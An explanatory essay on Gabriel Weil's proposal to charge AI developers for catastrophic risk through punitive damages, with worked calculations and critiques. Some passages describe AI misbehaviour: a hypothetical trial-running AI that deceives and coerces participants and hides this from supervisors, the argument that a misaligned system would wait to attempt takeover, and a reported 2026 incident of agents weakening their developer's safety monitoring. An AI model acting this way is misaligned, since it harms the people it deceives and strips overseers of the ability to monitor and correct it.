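Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, normally makes a company pay after it causes harm. This gives the company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. Weil proposes charging the company for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller, related harm occurs, through *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

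He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each. A court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

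In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages...*, Weil calculates how large an award must be for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the example, a $2 billion award is enough only if using such a dangerous system is certain to cause a smaller harm first. If the chance of a smaller harm were only 10%, the developer would expect to pay $200 million, so the award would have to rise to $20 billion.

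The distribution of harm therefore determines whether the proposal can work. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and harms up to that cap follow a power law with exponent a. The expected number of harms of at least $10 million each year is then 0.2% × 100,000^a. The table shows how large each award would have to be for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion a year.

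| Distribution of harm | Harms of at least $10 million a year | Punitive damages for each |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, index 1 | 200 | $10 million |
| Power law, index 0.6 | 2 | $1 billion |
| Power law, index 0.4 | 0.2 | $10 billion |
| Power law, index 0.25 | 0.04 | $56 billion |
| Two-point model | None before the catastrophe | No amount is enough |

At a tail index of 1, damages in ordinary lawsuits could cover the whole charge. At 0.25, a single award might bankrupt the developer, which is the problem Weil wanted to avoid. If AI causes either no harm or a catastrophe, there would be no smaller harms for victims to sue over.

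The smaller harms must also share a cause with the catastrophe. If a takeover would have different causes, a chatbot that invents a refund policy provides almost no evidence about it. Charging the developer billions for that mistake would encourage it to correct the chatbot's answers about refunds but would barely affect the risk of takeover.

Weil accepts that developers might learn to prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says punitive damages should depend heavily on how far precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court could then award huge punitive damages for the deceptive trial system but almost none for the refund mistake. This rule gives developers a better incentive, but it leaves fewer cases in which a court could charge them for the risk of catastrophe.

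Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the method would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce warnings, but he sees no strong reason to expect this problem. The argument that a misaligned system would wait until it could win gives a strong reason, at least for a takeover. Systems that attack too early would support Weil's position, as long as they harm someone who can sue. In 2026, OpenAI agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring. That incident might reveal more about the risk of a takeover than many injuries do, but it didn't by itself give an outsider a loss to claim for.

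There are legal obstacles too. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. He argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

A court would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate like this, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times that of the superforecasters. A disagreement of that size could raise an award from $2 billion to $16 billion.

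Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. They worry that courts will adapt too slowly and that developers may ignore the threat of lawsuits. Weil answers that legislatures could set the rules in advance and require developers to buy more insurance as their systems become more dangerous. Developers would then pay premiums before anyone was hurt. But an insurer charges only for claims it might have to pay, so premiums wouldn't make developers pay for the risk of extinction. If the law required full cover for a $1 trillion loss, the $80 billion yearly cost of capital would apply again.

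Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, objects more strongly, arguing that liability is inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse". He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on AI developers to discover and understand the risks. He wants governments or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce those risks in advance.

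Other proposals would make developers pay without waiting for a warning. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, to give them a reason to monitor one another. This could increase the money available after a disaster, but a large enough disaster would still cost more than the companies could pay.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge each a compulsory fee based on its risk. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. For a 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, even if no smaller harm ever happened. A fee for the risk of extinction would not fund compensation, but it could still work like a tax on risk, provided developers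 could lower it by making their systems safer.
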